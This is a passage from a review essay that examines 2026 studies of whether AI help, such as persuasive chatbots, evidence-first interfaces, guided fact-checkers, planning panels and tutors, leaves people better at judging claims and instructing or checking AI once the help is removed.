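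It could be hard to tell whether a user has learned to evaluate answers or only to look for the boxes in an interface panel. Without the panel, they might become suspicious of every answer, including the right ones, and that would help them score well on a test made up mostly of wrong answers.

None of these experiments directly tested whether practice with a scaffold teaches people only to check that its structure is present. The closest evidence, from Gor and colleagues' tournaments, is fairly encouraging. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' rate of choosing the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. But teams also saw how often each AI was right, so they may have learned which AIs to trust rather than how to judge an explanation.

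A direct test would have one group practise with the panel and another practise without it. Both groups would then judge right and wrong answers, half of each with the panel's structure and half without. If the first group had learned only to look for the structure, it would accept structured answers more often than the second group, whether the answers were right or wrong, and would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

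## Do people judge better alone after an AI has helped them judge?

To find out whether AI help leaves people better at judging, researchers have to take the help away and give people something new to judge. Four studies from 2026 did this with news, health claims and social media posts. People generally judged better while they had the help, but none of the studies shows that it made them better at telling true claims from false ones on their own. These results are only weak evidence that such help can't teach people to judge, because only two studies tested anything close to a scaffold and all four have serious flaws.

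All four studies also removed the AI along with its support. Their later tests used claims from the news and similar sources instead of an AI's answers, so they measured a related skill rather than the skill of checking AI outputs.

### A month with a persuasive chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain for four weeks. Participants had sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session they judged four news items, two real and two fabricated, each consisting of a headline and a picture. They then discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

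The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade participants. It argued for the right answer with evidence from a web search when a participant was wrong, and agreed and gave reasons when a participant was right. Participants who started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and those who started out right kept their answer in 99%.

Accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher after these conversations than before them. But when people judged new items alone at the end of each session, they did worse as the weeks went by, and their accuracy was 15.3 points lower at week 4 than at week 0. Accuracy at the start of each session changed less. Compared with week 0, it was 3.4 points higher at week 2 and 6.8 points lower at week 4, and both changes could be due to chance.

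Almost all of the decline at the end of sessions was on fabricated items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had just become more willing to believe everything, they would also have believed more of the real items. So if the items were equally hard in every session, people had become worse at telling real news from fake.

### What caused the decline?

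Rani and colleagues had no group that went through the same sessions without an AI, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't tell what caused the decline. People may have come to rely on the chatbot, been tired at the end of a 40-minute session, or grown bored with the study by the third session. Trattner makes the same criticism. Dropout can't explain the decline, since the researchers compared the same 67 people over time. But they had recruited 105, and the 28 who dropped out and the 10 who failed attention checks might have responded differently.

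The choice of items could also have caused the fall. The researchers spread 49 items over the three sessions, about 16 per session, and their analysis allowed for differences among people but not among items. Each person judged only four new items at the end of a session, so a fall of 15.3 points means getting about 0.6 fewer of the four right. A few unusually convincing fakes in the last session could have caused a fall of that size.

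Rani and colleagues suggest that using the AI caused some of the decline in accuracy, because the decline was larger at the end of sessions than at the start. But they don't report a test of whether the two declines differed. Based on their published figures, the 8.5-point gap between them has a standard error of about six points, so chance could easily account for it.

Judgements made at the start of a session measure lasting skill better, because two weeks had passed since the last conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the change from week 0 to week 4 runs from −15.3 to +1.7 points. If the items were equally hard in both weeks, a large gain is unlikely, but people may have lost a good deal of skill or none. The study gives stronger support to the claim in its title, that the conversations built no lasting skill, than to the warning in its abstract that AI may degrade people's abilities.

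Participants' own accounts are hard to interpret. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as people who began by doubting the chatbot and ended by trusting it. One of them said at week 4 that the chatbot had taught them to compare several credible sources. The researchers consider this group's confidence misplaced, but they cite an average decline across all participants. They also quote the same participant as an example of two supposedly distinct types, growing sceptics and people who had become dependent.

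### Did guiding questions help?

The chatbot used different strategies in different conversations, such as asking guiding questions or pointing out flaws in a picture. Rani and colleagues had a language model classify the conversations by 21 such strategies, then measured how each one correlated with accuracy on fabricated items.

| Strategy | Accuracy before the conversation | Accuracy with the chatbot | Accuracy alone afterwards |
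|---|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 0.46 | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| Asking how confident the person was | – | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Giving the answer at the start | −0.31 | – | – |

Guiding questions were associated with slightly worse judgement during the conversation but better judgement afterwards. This resembles the experiments in which harder practice led to better learning. Rani and colleagues suggest that such questions work as a scaffold.

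The evidence linking guiding questions to later accuracy is thin. The correlation was barely significant (p = 0.047), and it was one of up to 63 between 21 strategies and three measures of accuracy. About three in 63 would be significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. The published percentages also imply that the correlations rest on about 48 cases.

The direction of cause is just as uncertain. When the chatbot gave the answer at once, this was associated with lower accuracy *before* the conversations, and some of those judgements came before anyone had used the chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue with people who were wrong, so poor judges would have got more arguments and answers. Good judges may have got more questions because there was less to correct.

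Asking people how sure they are is a common reflective prompt, yet it was more strongly associated with poor judgement afterwards than guiding questions were with good judgement. This is another reason to be cautious about building a scaffold from these correlations. An experiment could settle both points by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks guiding questions, one that asks about confidence or one that gives the answer.

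### Why persuasion is a weak test of scaffolds

A scaffold prepares someone to do a task alone, but the chatbot in this study did most of the task itself and then argued for the result. Participants could do well just by agreeing with it, and one described being "fairly passive" while it checked the stories.

The chatbot's accuracy also depended on web search, which people can't use when they later judge a picture and headline by eye. In preliminary tests, it classified every item correctly when it could search the web and see the picture, but got fewer than half right when it had the picture but couldn't search.

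People also had little reason to check the chatbot. Before the study, the researchers removed the six items their system had misclassified, so accepting its verdict was nearly always the best choice.

If a chatbot persuaded the woman with the extension lead that a 13-amp lead can carry only about 3,000 watts, she would be safe that evening, but she might still not know how to work out the limit for a 10-amp lead. Her failure would show that being persuaded of a fact doesn't teach a method. The month-long study is good evidence about being persuaded, but it has little bearing on interfaces that make people do the checking, such as a panel that made her do the multiplication.

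### Looking at the evidence first

The study of 552 American adults that Trattner uses to illustrate his framework comes closer. It randomly assigned people to practise on ten health claims with answer-first AI, evidence-first AI, or sources but no AI.

Evidence-first practice makes people judge before they see the AI's verdict. Comparing it with answer-first practice tests whether this cognitive forcing function builds more lasting skill. After a median of eight days, 474 people (86%) came back and judged 16 new claims, with cards summarising the evidence but no AI answer.

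The evidence-first group's odds of judging a claim correctly were 0.791 times those of the answer-first group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.624 to 1.002. If the answer-first group had judged 70% of the claims correctly, this ratio would put the evidence-first group at about 65%, with an interval from 59% to 70%. The data almost rule out an advantage for the evidence-first group, at least among people who came back, but they don't establish a disadvantage. Trattner's test of whether the groups were equivalent to within five points was inconclusive.

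The results right after practice point the same way. Everyone in the two AI groups judged four new claims with the AI and then four more without it:

| | Answer-first | Evidence-first |
|---|---|---|
| First four claims, with the AI | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| Last four claims, without the AI | 69.2% | 64.3% |

The drop in accuracy within each group isn't a clean measure of Tool-Removal Cost, because the unaided claims always came last. But both groups followed the same order, so they can be compared with each other. People who had practised judging before they saw the verdict were slightly more accurate than the other group with the AI and slightly less accurate without it. Trattner reports no significance test for these differences, so they may be due to chance.

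This is discouraging for the idea that answering first builds skill. There are several reasons why it may not apply elsewhere:

- Ten claims in one sitting is very little practice.
- The assistant always gave the correct verdict, so nobody could learn to catch its mistakes.
- The evidence cards did part of the work in the later test. People had to weigh evidence that someone else had found, and a scaffold that taught them to look for evidence would have gained them nothing.
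- The two interfaces differed in more than order. They also gave people different chances to commit to a judgement, revise it and get feedback.

Trattner doesn't report how the group that practised with sources did at the follow-up, and he leaves the full analysis to a separate manuscript. Without that result, we can't tell whether either kind of AI practice left people better or worse off than practice without AI. No group skipped the practice, so we also can't tell whether the AI groups learned anything from it. The researchers wrote their analysis plan in advance but did not register it publicly.

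### Guided checking or searching alone

The most direct test of a withdrawn scaffold is an experiment on an AI fact-checking system by Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*. The system can look up who published a claim, find professional fact-checks, break the claim into smaller questions and present arguments on both sides. It had 961 American participants, in four groups:

- In the guided version, people chose which of these steps to take. The system asked for their view after each one, and for a final verdict at the end.
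- In the summary version, the system gave its verdict at once, with sources.
- A third group checked the claims themselves, using any websites or tools they liked.
- A fourth group read unrelated news and checked nothing.

About ten days later, people judged five claims that nobody in the study had seen before, without the system.

| Group | Accuracy in the first session | Accuracy on new claims ten days later | Came back |
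|---|---|---|---|
| Guided version | 83.5% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Summary version | 84.0% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% | 45.8% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67.3% |

Both versions of the system raised accuracy in the first session by about 25 points over unrelated news. Ten days later, that advantage had disappeared on new claims. In the published figures, the difference between the guided version and unrelated news was then −2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +5. A small lasting benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

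People had even lost most of what they had learned about the original claims. Those who had used the guided version judged 84% of these claims correctly in the first session and 58% ten days later. They still scored nine points higher than people who had read unrelated news, whose accuracy on the same claims also fell.

Churina and colleagues randomly assigned people to the guided, summary and news groups, so this part of the experiment is fairly strong. It shows that a single session with the guided version (median 14 minutes) taught people little or nothing they could use on new claims. It provides less evidence about longer practice or gradual withdrawal of support. The researchers call their follow-up a "fading test", but they removed the system all at once.

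Another problem with the guided version was that it could reveal the verdict it was supposed to leave to the user. The system could find a professional fact-check for nearly every claim. In a published example, a participant asks whether anyone has checked a claim about the language app Duolingo, and the system shows her a rating of "True" from Snopes, a fact-checking site. She then doesn't have to weigh the other evidence. This may be why the guided and summary versions led to almost the same accuracy in the first session.

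### Did people learn more by searching for themselves?

Ten days later, the people who had searched for themselves did much better than everyone else, and Churina and colleagues conclude that practice without AI is more likely to produce lasting improvement. In Trattner's terms, the guided version had an Epistemic Transfer Effect of about −3 points compared with no practice and about −18 points compared with active practice. This finding fits research in which people remember more of what they work out for themselves, but it comes from the weakest comparison in the study.

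The researchers added the search group later, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. Fewer than half of the group came back, and those who did had scored 75.8% in the first session, compared with 71.0% for those who didn't. That difference could be due to chance, but the people who returned may also have been keener on checking things. Participants rated the group's second session 3.5 out of 5 and every other session at least 4.4, which suggests that many found the search group's second session a chore.

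Churina and colleagues tried to allow for this by making a worst-case assumption. They removed the search group's top scorers in proportion to how far its return rate fell short of each of the other groups' rates, which cut about a third of the people who had come back. Those who remained still averaged 63% to 67%, higher than the other groups, but the difference was no longer significant.

The search group's later score is surprising. In the first session, the group had the whole web available and judged about 76% of claims correctly. Ten days later, supposedly without tools, it judged 77% of the new claims correctly. The new claims can't have been much easier, since the group that read unrelated news improved by only about three points. Some of the searchers may have kept searching, and the researchers can't rule this out because they did not log what the group consulted.

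If that happened, people may have come away from the practice with a habit of looking things up. That habit could be more useful in everyday life than being slightly better at spotting false claims, but the test was supposed to measure unaided judgement.

Greater suspicion could also explain some of the advantage. Of the ten claims for which the paper gives first-session scores, six were false, two were true and two were mixed. If the new claims had a similar balance, people could have raised their scores by rejecting more claims of every kind. The paper gives only overall accuracy for the new claims, which isn't enough to calculate d′.

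Churina and colleagues also report that people who used the guided version kept up their checking habits, although their accuracy did not last. Their measure doesn't support the claim about habits. It is the absolute size of the change in strategy use between the end of the first session and the follow-up, so someone who gave up every new habit would get a high score. The reported change at follow-up, about 1.4 to 1.6 standard deviations, is almost exactly as large as the original gain, as one would expect if the habits had vanished.

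Using more strategies in the first session also didn't predict better judgement later. Each additional strategy was associated with later accuracy about 0.5 points lower on average (confidence interval −3.3 to +2.3). Going through more of the steps with the system's help doesn't seem to have been enough for people to learn them.

### Caution about climate posts

A small study did find an effect that lasted after the AI help ended. In *Beyond AI*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people, most of them from universities, to rate the credibility of nine social media posts about climate change from −5 (not credible) to +5 (completely credible). Participants rated three posts alone, then three with AI help, then three more alone. For the AI-assisted posts, a sidebar showed credibility ratings and explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini, and participants could open a chatbot to ask for more.

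The average rating was −1.20 before the AI helped, −2.29 with its help and −1.98 afterwards. The final ratings were significantly lower than the first ones, so some of the caution remained after the AI's help ended.

It is impossible to say whether people had become more discerning, because each of the nine posts combined a scientific map from a credible institution with a misleading headline. With no accurate posts to rate, participants who had become better at spotting misleading headlines would give the same low ratings as those who had begun to distrust everything.

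Liu and colleagues recognise this and do not treat greater scepticism as better calibration. They do claim a lasting improvement in reasoning, because participants' written explanations referred to evidence more often and to prior knowledge less often after using the AI. This result is more interesting than the lower ratings because it concerns how people reached their judgements. But the researchers counted how often people gave each kind of reason, and a person can cite evidence and still misread it. Misreading was a real danger here because each post contained a genuine map from a respectable source.

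The study also had no comparison group, and everyone went through the three phases in the same order, with different posts in each. The last three posts may have looked less credible than the first three. Participants may also have grown warier because the researchers kept asking them about credibility. Liu and colleagues mention this possibility, citing research in which drawing people's attention to accuracy reduced their belief in misinformation. Since the paper describes no delay before the final ratings, the caution may have lasted only minutes.

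### How to tell learning from caution

A better test would include claims people should accept as well as claims they should reject. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a theoretical paper without data from human participants, adds a third kind: claims on which people should withhold judgement because the evidence is insufficient. Suppose a company says that its sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The drink may help people who rarely exercise, but the trial can't show that it does. The general rule is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those in the study.

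Learning this rule should help people judge all three kinds of claim more accurately, but only where the rule matters, whereas caution alone will make them reject or doubt more claims of every sort. In Trattner's simulation, a moderate rise in caution lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on claims that people should accept and raised it by 4.3 points on each of the other two kinds. These changes were almost the same for rules the simulated people had practised and for one they had not. A study can therefore distinguish learning from caution by reporting accuracy for each kind of claim and including a rule that nobody practised.

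None of the four studies did this. Rani and colleagues come closest, since they reported real and fabricated items separately. They found that participants were worse at telling the two apart, rather than more or less cautious.

### Can an assistant that is always right teach people to check?

The studies of news items, health claims and fact-checks also all used an AI that was nearly always right. The assistant in the 552-person study showed only correct verdicts, and Churina and colleagues' system got all ten claims right when the researchers checked it afterwards.

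Trattner argues that this could be why so little remains. In his theory, people learn a rule mainly by trying to apply it themselves, even if they fail, and then reading a correct explanation. Copying a right answer teaches them very little. People who find that an assistant is always right can sensibly stop checking it, so a perfect assistant might teach them less than one that sometimes makes mistakes. He calls this the "accuracy paradox".

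A designer could avoid the problem by asking a question that the AI's verdict doesn't answer. If the AI says the evidence on the sports drink is insufficient, a user can repeat that without reading about the trial. But the interface could ask which change to the trial would alter the verdict: younger athletes, ten weeks instead of eight, or people who rarely exercise. To answer, the user has to notice that the trial studied the wrong people.

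Evidence-first practice may have done no better than answer-first practice because people in the evidence-first group made quick guesses while they waited for the verdict. An interface can require a judgement without getting anyone to examine the evidence. There is no published measure of how carefully either group looked at the evidence, so this explanation remains a guess.

There are good reasons to doubt Trattner's theory. Beginners often learn well by studying worked examples, which would make reading an explanation more valuable than he assumes. He concedes that the benefits he predicts would then shrink. Doubt might also make people think harder or pay more attention to corrections, so its effect wouldn't depend only on whether they checked. Trattner also assumes that a correct explanation from an independent source follows every claim. Churina and colleagues didn't tell participants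 which claims were true, even at the end of a session, so their experiment doesn't test the theory.

Trattner's simulated users checked 16% of claims when the assistant was always right and 57% when it sometimes erred. Three months later, when both groups worked without an assistant, those who had used the erring one were typically 3.6 points more accurate than those who had used the one that was always right. Trattner built the direction of this result into the model, so it isn't evidence that real people learn this way.

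He proposes an experiment to test the theory. Some people would be told that the assistant is always right and others that it makes mistakes at a certain rate, but it would make no mistakes for either group. If the theory is correct, after practising on questions whose answers they could copy, the warned group should judge better months later. After practice on questions that force everyone to check, the warning should make no difference.

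## Do habits of working with AI last when only the scaffold is removed?

A user who loses a scaffold, such as a checking panel, will usually still have the chatbot. In some studies people later worked without any AI, but a few experiments removed only the scaffold. These experiments offer some evidence that people keep giving an AI more careful instructions, at least for a short time. None tested whether people became better at catching its mistakes.

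### Planning panels for one task only

The largest study is a writing experiment that Kewenig and colleagues ran at Microsoft Research. They recruited American workers online and analysed the 297 who completed two persuasive briefs with a chatbot based on GPT-5.3. One brief advised a city on whether to give its employees a four-day week, and the other advised a consulting firm's client on introducing hybrid work. The order of the topics varied between participants.

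Everyone had a chat window beside an editable document. For the first brief only, 153 randomly chosen people also had planning panels, which worked like this:

1. The writer typed a first request, such as asking for a proposal on the four-day week.
2. Instead of drafting, the tool opened a panel about her goals. She filled in or edited fields for the message, the intended reader, the effect she wanted on that reader, the main aim of the writing, and how much depth it needed.
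3. A second panel divided the task into parts. It offered ways of analysing the problem, a structure for the brief, and a field for critical considerations. The AI generated these options from her request and her earlier choices.
4. She could edit the options or ask in her own words for different ones.
5. The tool then wrote a draft based on her choices, and she could revise it by hand or with more prompts.

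The other 144 people could do the same planning by typing, but nothing prompted them to. For the second brief, nobody had panels.

| | First brief, with panels | First brief, no panels | Second brief, panels earlier | Second brief, never had panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2.99 | 2.90 | 2.98 | 2.92 |
| Minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Mental load (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.93 |
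| Prompt score (0 to 39) | – | – | 14.43 | 11.07 |
| Named the topic three days later | 65% | 46% | 54% | 38% |

Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the briefs on seven qualities, including clarity of recommendation, strength of argument and credibility of evidence. The panel group scored higher than the other group by 0.29 standard deviations (Hedges' g) with the panels and by 0.21 after they were removed. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.21 means that a random brief from the panel group would beat a random brief from the other group about 56% of the time.

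GPT-5.4 also scored everything people typed to the chatbot while writing the second brief. It gave points for stating a clear goal, for example by naming the audience or setting limits, and for breaking the work into ordered parts. People who had used the panels scored higher on both. Kewenig and colleagues suggest that the better prompts explain the better briefs, but they report no test of this.

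The panels added about 11 minutes to the first brief and increased mental load, but both differences disappeared with the second brief. People with panels also rated the AI as less helpful (4.40 against 4.77 out of 5) and felt less in control of it (3.78 against 4.09). If the panels had been optional, many people might have turned them off before getting any benefit.

### How much carried over?

The lasting gain in quality was small and uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.136 points on the four-point scale, while topic alone changed scores by 0.25 points. The difference on the second brief would just miss significance (p ≈ 0.07) in a simple calculation from the published averages, but it is significant (p = 0.037) after adjusting for topic and people's backgrounds. Adjusting for topic is sensible because it affected scores so much. But Kewenig and colleagues did not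 preregister the study, so readers can't check whether they chose this analysis before seeing the results.

The prompt scores need context because many people barely instructed the AI. For the second brief, 119 of the 297 people pasted in at least half of the scenario description or the task reminder, even though the researchers offered a £20 bonus for each brief in the top five. They made up 36.6% of the panel group and 43.8% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2).

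The researchers gave a prompt score of zero to everyone who pasted in the scenario, even if they added their own instructions. That seems harsh, because the scenario already described the role and the assignment, and giving it to the AI can be a sensible way to start. Without these people, the average prompt score is 22.8 for the panel group and 19.7 for the others. So a little under half of the difference in prompt scores comes from how many people pasted the scenario, and the rest comes from how the people who didn't paste it wrote their prompts.

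The groups also differed by chance at the start, when 39% of the panel group and 53% of the other group used AI daily. The analysis adjusted for this, and how often people used AI had almost no relation to the quality of their briefs, so the difference probably doesn't explain the better writing. An effect on the prompts is harder to rule out, because people who use AI daily may have firmer habits, including pasting.

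The second brief also came in the same session as the first, and both were about working arrangements. Someone who had just filled in a field for the intended reader could easily remember to mention the reader in her next prompt. Kewenig and colleagues call this "short-lag transfer" and don't claim it would last for weeks. In the terms used earlier, it is near transfer with almost no delay.

### Headings and the AI grader

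GPT-5.4's grades initially depended partly on layout. Briefs written with the panels had more headings and more closely marked sections, and briefs with these features tended to get higher grades than the human ratings could explain. The researchers therefore removed all the formatting, left the words of the headings as ordinary lines, and graded the briefs again. The quality scores above come from this second round. Otherwise, the researchers might have mistaken some of the panels' effect on layout for better writing.

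People also rated a sample of the briefs. On the 107 used for comparison, they scored the panel group 0.44 points higher on the first brief and 0.43 higher on the second. GPT-5.4 scored the panel group only about 0.07 points higher each time on the same briefs, and the difference was not significant in this smaller sample. The human ratings are reassuring because they don't depend on an AI. But the raters saw the briefs with their formatting, so the headings may have impressed them too. There are no human ratings of unformatted briefs to show how much the formatting mattered.

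### Who remembered the topics?

About three days later, the researchers asked people what each brief had been about. Only 159 replied, in almost equal proportions from the two groups. The panel group remembered both topics better, but the estimates are very imprecise. For the second brief, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.02 to 17.57.

The scoring rule makes the result for the second brief even harder to interpret. The researchers accepted either topic as a correct answer for either brief, in case people mixed up the order. Someone who remembered only the four-day week could therefore get credit for both briefs by naming it twice. The panel group had spent much longer on the first topic, so some of their better recall of the second may be recall of the first.

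People were also asked in the survey to write down what they remembered of their proposals. Their answers would be better evidence of how much they had thought about the work, but the paper reports results only for the topics. Remembering a topic is very different from being able to judge what an AI wrote about it.

### Instructing an AI and checking it

The most important limit is that the panels helped people specify work, not evaluate it. Suppose the woman with the extension lead had practised with them. She might now write:

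> I'm in Britain and want to run a 2,000-watt heater and a 1,500-watt kettle from one 13-amp extension lead. Tell me yes or no, show the calculation, and list any risks.

This is a much better prompt than "Can I plug both in?" The chatbot could still reply that the lead can carry 3,900 watts. Her prompt would score well for clarity, but she would be safe only if she questioned the figure.

Good instructions can make an AI's answer easier to check. Because she asked for the calculation, she may see 230 multiplied by 13 and notice that the result is wrong. Naming the country might also prevent an error about the voltage. But the same instructions could make a wrong answer more persuasive, since it would have the form she requested. Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether better prompting leads people to accept fewer mistakes.

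Kewenig and colleagues write that the second panel "targeted actionability and verification", but they didn't give anyone a draft with known errors or count how many errors people caught.

The other measures give little sign of better checking. After the first brief, the panel group reported breaking the task into smaller steps much more than the others (4.03 against 3.24 out of 5). But on four questions about checking the brief's relevance, organisation, clarity and fit with the task, the estimated effects were all slightly negative, though none was significant. None of these questions covered checking the AI's facts.

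The grades for credible evidence are also unclear. GPT-5.4 gave the panel group significantly higher grades on the first brief but not the second, while the human raters gave it significantly higher grades on the second but not the first. The grading criteria were specific, relevant and credible support, with no instruction to look anything up, so a plausible invented statistic could have scored well.

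Kewenig and colleagues argue that planning skills will matter more as AI systems carry out longer tasks from a single instruction. People will have fewer chances to step in, and each instruction will have greater consequences. This is a good reason to teach people to specify work, and equally to verify the result, which could contain many more steps than a two-page brief and take much longer to check.

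### Six weeks with an AI tutor

A study of robotics students tested habits over a longer period. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, randomly assigned students at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, to one of two AI tutors for three programming labs over six weeks. Both tutors used GPT-5 and the course materials:

- The Socratic tutor answered students' questions with open-ended questions of its own instead of solutions.
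- The prompt-refinement tutor assessed each prompt for clarity and for whether it showed what the student was trying to understand. If the prompt fell short, the tutor explained why and suggested two alternatives. It answered only when the prompt was good enough.

The students then worked in teams on a three-week project. They could use the same chatbot without the tutoring, and 52 of them chose to. The researchers sorted these students by the kinds of prompts they wrote:

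| Main pattern during the project | After the Socratic tutor | After the prompt-refinement tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in order to understand | 13 | 4 |
| Asking for code | 14 | 11 |
| Asking for help with bugs | 2 | 8 |

The two groups differed significantly (p = 0.017), although they had shown similar patterns in the last lab. Students who had used the tutor that worked directly on their prompts later wrote fewer prompts aimed at understanding. This may be because they could get through the tutor's checks without much thought. In the last lab, they pasted 17 of its 35 suggested prompts unchanged. Yet students rated this tutor as more useful for learning and for writing good prompts.

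The comparison has several weaknesses. Students chose whether to use the chatbot during the project, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Teammates may also have influenced one another's prompts, but the test treats every student as independent. Every group had a tutor, so it isn't clear whether the Socratic tutor improved students' habits or the other tutor made them worse.

Brender and colleagues also report that students with the Socratic tutor learned more in the last lab. These students started that lab with lower scores, which left them more room to improve. In the published model, they finished only about 0.2 standard deviations ahead.

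In an oral exam on the project, teams with more students who asked the chatbot questions to understand the material did better than teams with more students who mainly asked about bugs. Such questions may help people learn, or students who want to understand the material may both ask more about it and study harder. The exam tested the theory behind the project, and nobody tested whether students noticed when the chatbot was wrong. A student who asks it to explain some code may find an error, or may get a convincing explanation of code that doesn't work.

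### When the habits did not last

The same research group had found no lasting change in an earlier experiment. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?*, gave 26 robotics students a form for writing prompts during two labs, while 32 others used ordinary ChatGPT. Students with the form chose whether they wanted to understand something, write code or fix a bug, then filled in blanks that the system combined into a prompt. In a third lab, everyone used ordinary ChatGPT.

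In the second lab, students with the form wrote a larger share of clear requests for code (p = 0.036) and typed more of their prompts themselves instead of pasting them. In the third lab, neither difference was significant. The groups also showed no clear difference on the programming tasks or the tests of learning, but the study was too small to rule one out.

This doesn't contradict the results from Microsoft. Even if the form had improved later prompts as much as Kewenig and colleagues' panels did, an experiment with 58 students would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. The gain in the second lab is also uncertain, because the researchers ran many comparisons and this was one of the few significant ones. The form gave students blanks to fill in, whereas the panels suggested content, and these students took their final test in a separate lab rather than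 minutes later.

Asked what they would use in future, 60% of the students wanted only ChatGPT and 12% wanted only the form. Of the 40 reasons given for preferring ChatGPT, 14 were that the form added nothing useful, 11 that ChatGPT had a better interface, and nine that they were used to it. Only two were about having to fill in several sections. Most of these students seem to have given up the form because they saw no benefit in it, not because it was too much work.

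Brender and colleagues conclude that teachers may need to explain why a way of prompting helps, and that two sessions are too few to change an established habit. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either of them.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have removed a scaffold for evaluating AI answers, left the AI in place, and tested days later whether people caught errors planted in its answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), for instance, tests interface changes meant to stop learners from handing their work to an AI, but it measures their later performance without the AI. Because the relevant work is scattered across several fields, such an experiment could have gone unnoticed.

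*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) has the closest design. In the study, 34 employees of a large company answered eight questions about topics such as parental leave and travel policy. Each question came with a reference document and an AI's suggested answer, and four of the suggestions were wrong. On half the questions, employees also had one of three supports: they wrote their own answer first, read the document first, or saw highlighting on passages that resembled the AI's answer.

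These supports improved the employees' answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from wrong suggestions. Some wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text, even when the two conflicted. For example, an employee could work out the right length of disability leave from the document and still send a colleague two different figures.

People in the answer-first group used more of the AI's text on the tasks without that step. Ashktorab and colleagues presented the tasks in random order within a session of about half an hour, so many of the tasks without the step came before people had practised with it. The result therefore shows the step's effect while it is present, but is weak evidence about whether a habit lasts once the step is removed.

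A proper test would have to measure how well people instruct the AI separately from how well they check its answers. If people wrote their own prompts in the final test, those who had learned to write better ones might get fewer wrong answers and so appear better at checking. Researchers could avoid this by showing everyone the same AI answers, some right and some wrong. They could then let people write their own prompts in a separate task, to see whether better prompts also reduce the number of mistakes people accept.

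The test would also have to be large. If the lasting effect on checking were as small as the panels' effect on the second brief, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If only half the participants came back, as in Kewenig and colleagues' follow-up, researchers would have to start with about 700 in each group.

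## Which kinds of AI help leave a skill behind?

Until someone runs that experiment, designers have to use evidence about other skills to predict which scaffolds will teach people to check AI answers. Researchers have compared different kinds of AI help in nutrition, exercise advice, arithmetic, programming and statistics, and then tested people without the AI. None of these tests asked people to find mistakes in an AI's answers, so the results are indirect evidence.

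### How help can teach or replace a skill

Suppose the woman with the extension lead asks a chatbot a similar question every week. Whether she learns to work out safe loads herself probably depends on four things:

- Who does the key step? If the chatbot multiplies volts by amps, she practises only reading the result. If it gives her the formula and leaves the multiplication to her, she practises what she will need later.
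- Does she commit to an answer before she sees the AI's? A wrong guess can show her what she doesn't know. If she sees the right figure first, she may feel that she knew it already.
- Does she get feedback she can trust? Without it, she may practise a mistake.
- Does her effort go into the thing she needs to learn? Waiting 30 seconds for an answer is tedious, but it teaches her nothing about electricity.

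The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow people down during practice but help them learn. Recalling a passage instead of rereading it is one example, and the guiding questions in Rani and colleagues' news study may be another. An obstacle helps only if the learner can overcome it by doing something she will need to do again. For example, someone who has never heard of volts gains little from a chatbot that withholds the answer.

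### An explanation without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, varied who did the key step. They asked people which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Participants needed each fact for three questions about different meals: one before any help, one with some kind of help, and one afterwards.

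The researchers ran three experiments, each with 221 to 268 people and each comparing one AI design with two kinds of ordinary feedback. For some facts, people answered and then learned only whether they were right. For others, they also got a one-sentence explanation. The simulated AI was always correct, although the researchers had warned people that it might not be.

The table shows how much people learned as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who went from 50% to 75% would score 0.5.

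| AI design | Learning with the AI | Learning with right-or-wrong feedback | Learning with feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three AI designs helped people choose better at the time. But when the AI recommended an answer, people learned no more than they did from right-or-wrong feedback. They learned significantly more when it gave only the explanation, about as much as they did from feedback with an explanation. That explanation left them very little to do. For example, once they knew that avocados are rich in fat, they only had to find the avocado.

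The comparisons within each row are randomised, but those between rows are not, because each design had its own experiment and participants. The recommendation experiment used mostly unpaid volunteers, while the explanation-only experiment used mostly paid workers. That probably doesn't explain the difference, since Gajos and Mamykina got the same result when they repeated the explanation-only experiment with volunteers. The screen layout may have contributed, because arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design and to the recommended answer in the others. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone than others did.

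The most surprising result is that people learned only about a third as much from the answer-first design as from ordinary feedback with the same explanation. In the answer-first design, they committed to an answer before seeing the right one and the explanation. Each person tried both, so differences between people can't explain the gap.

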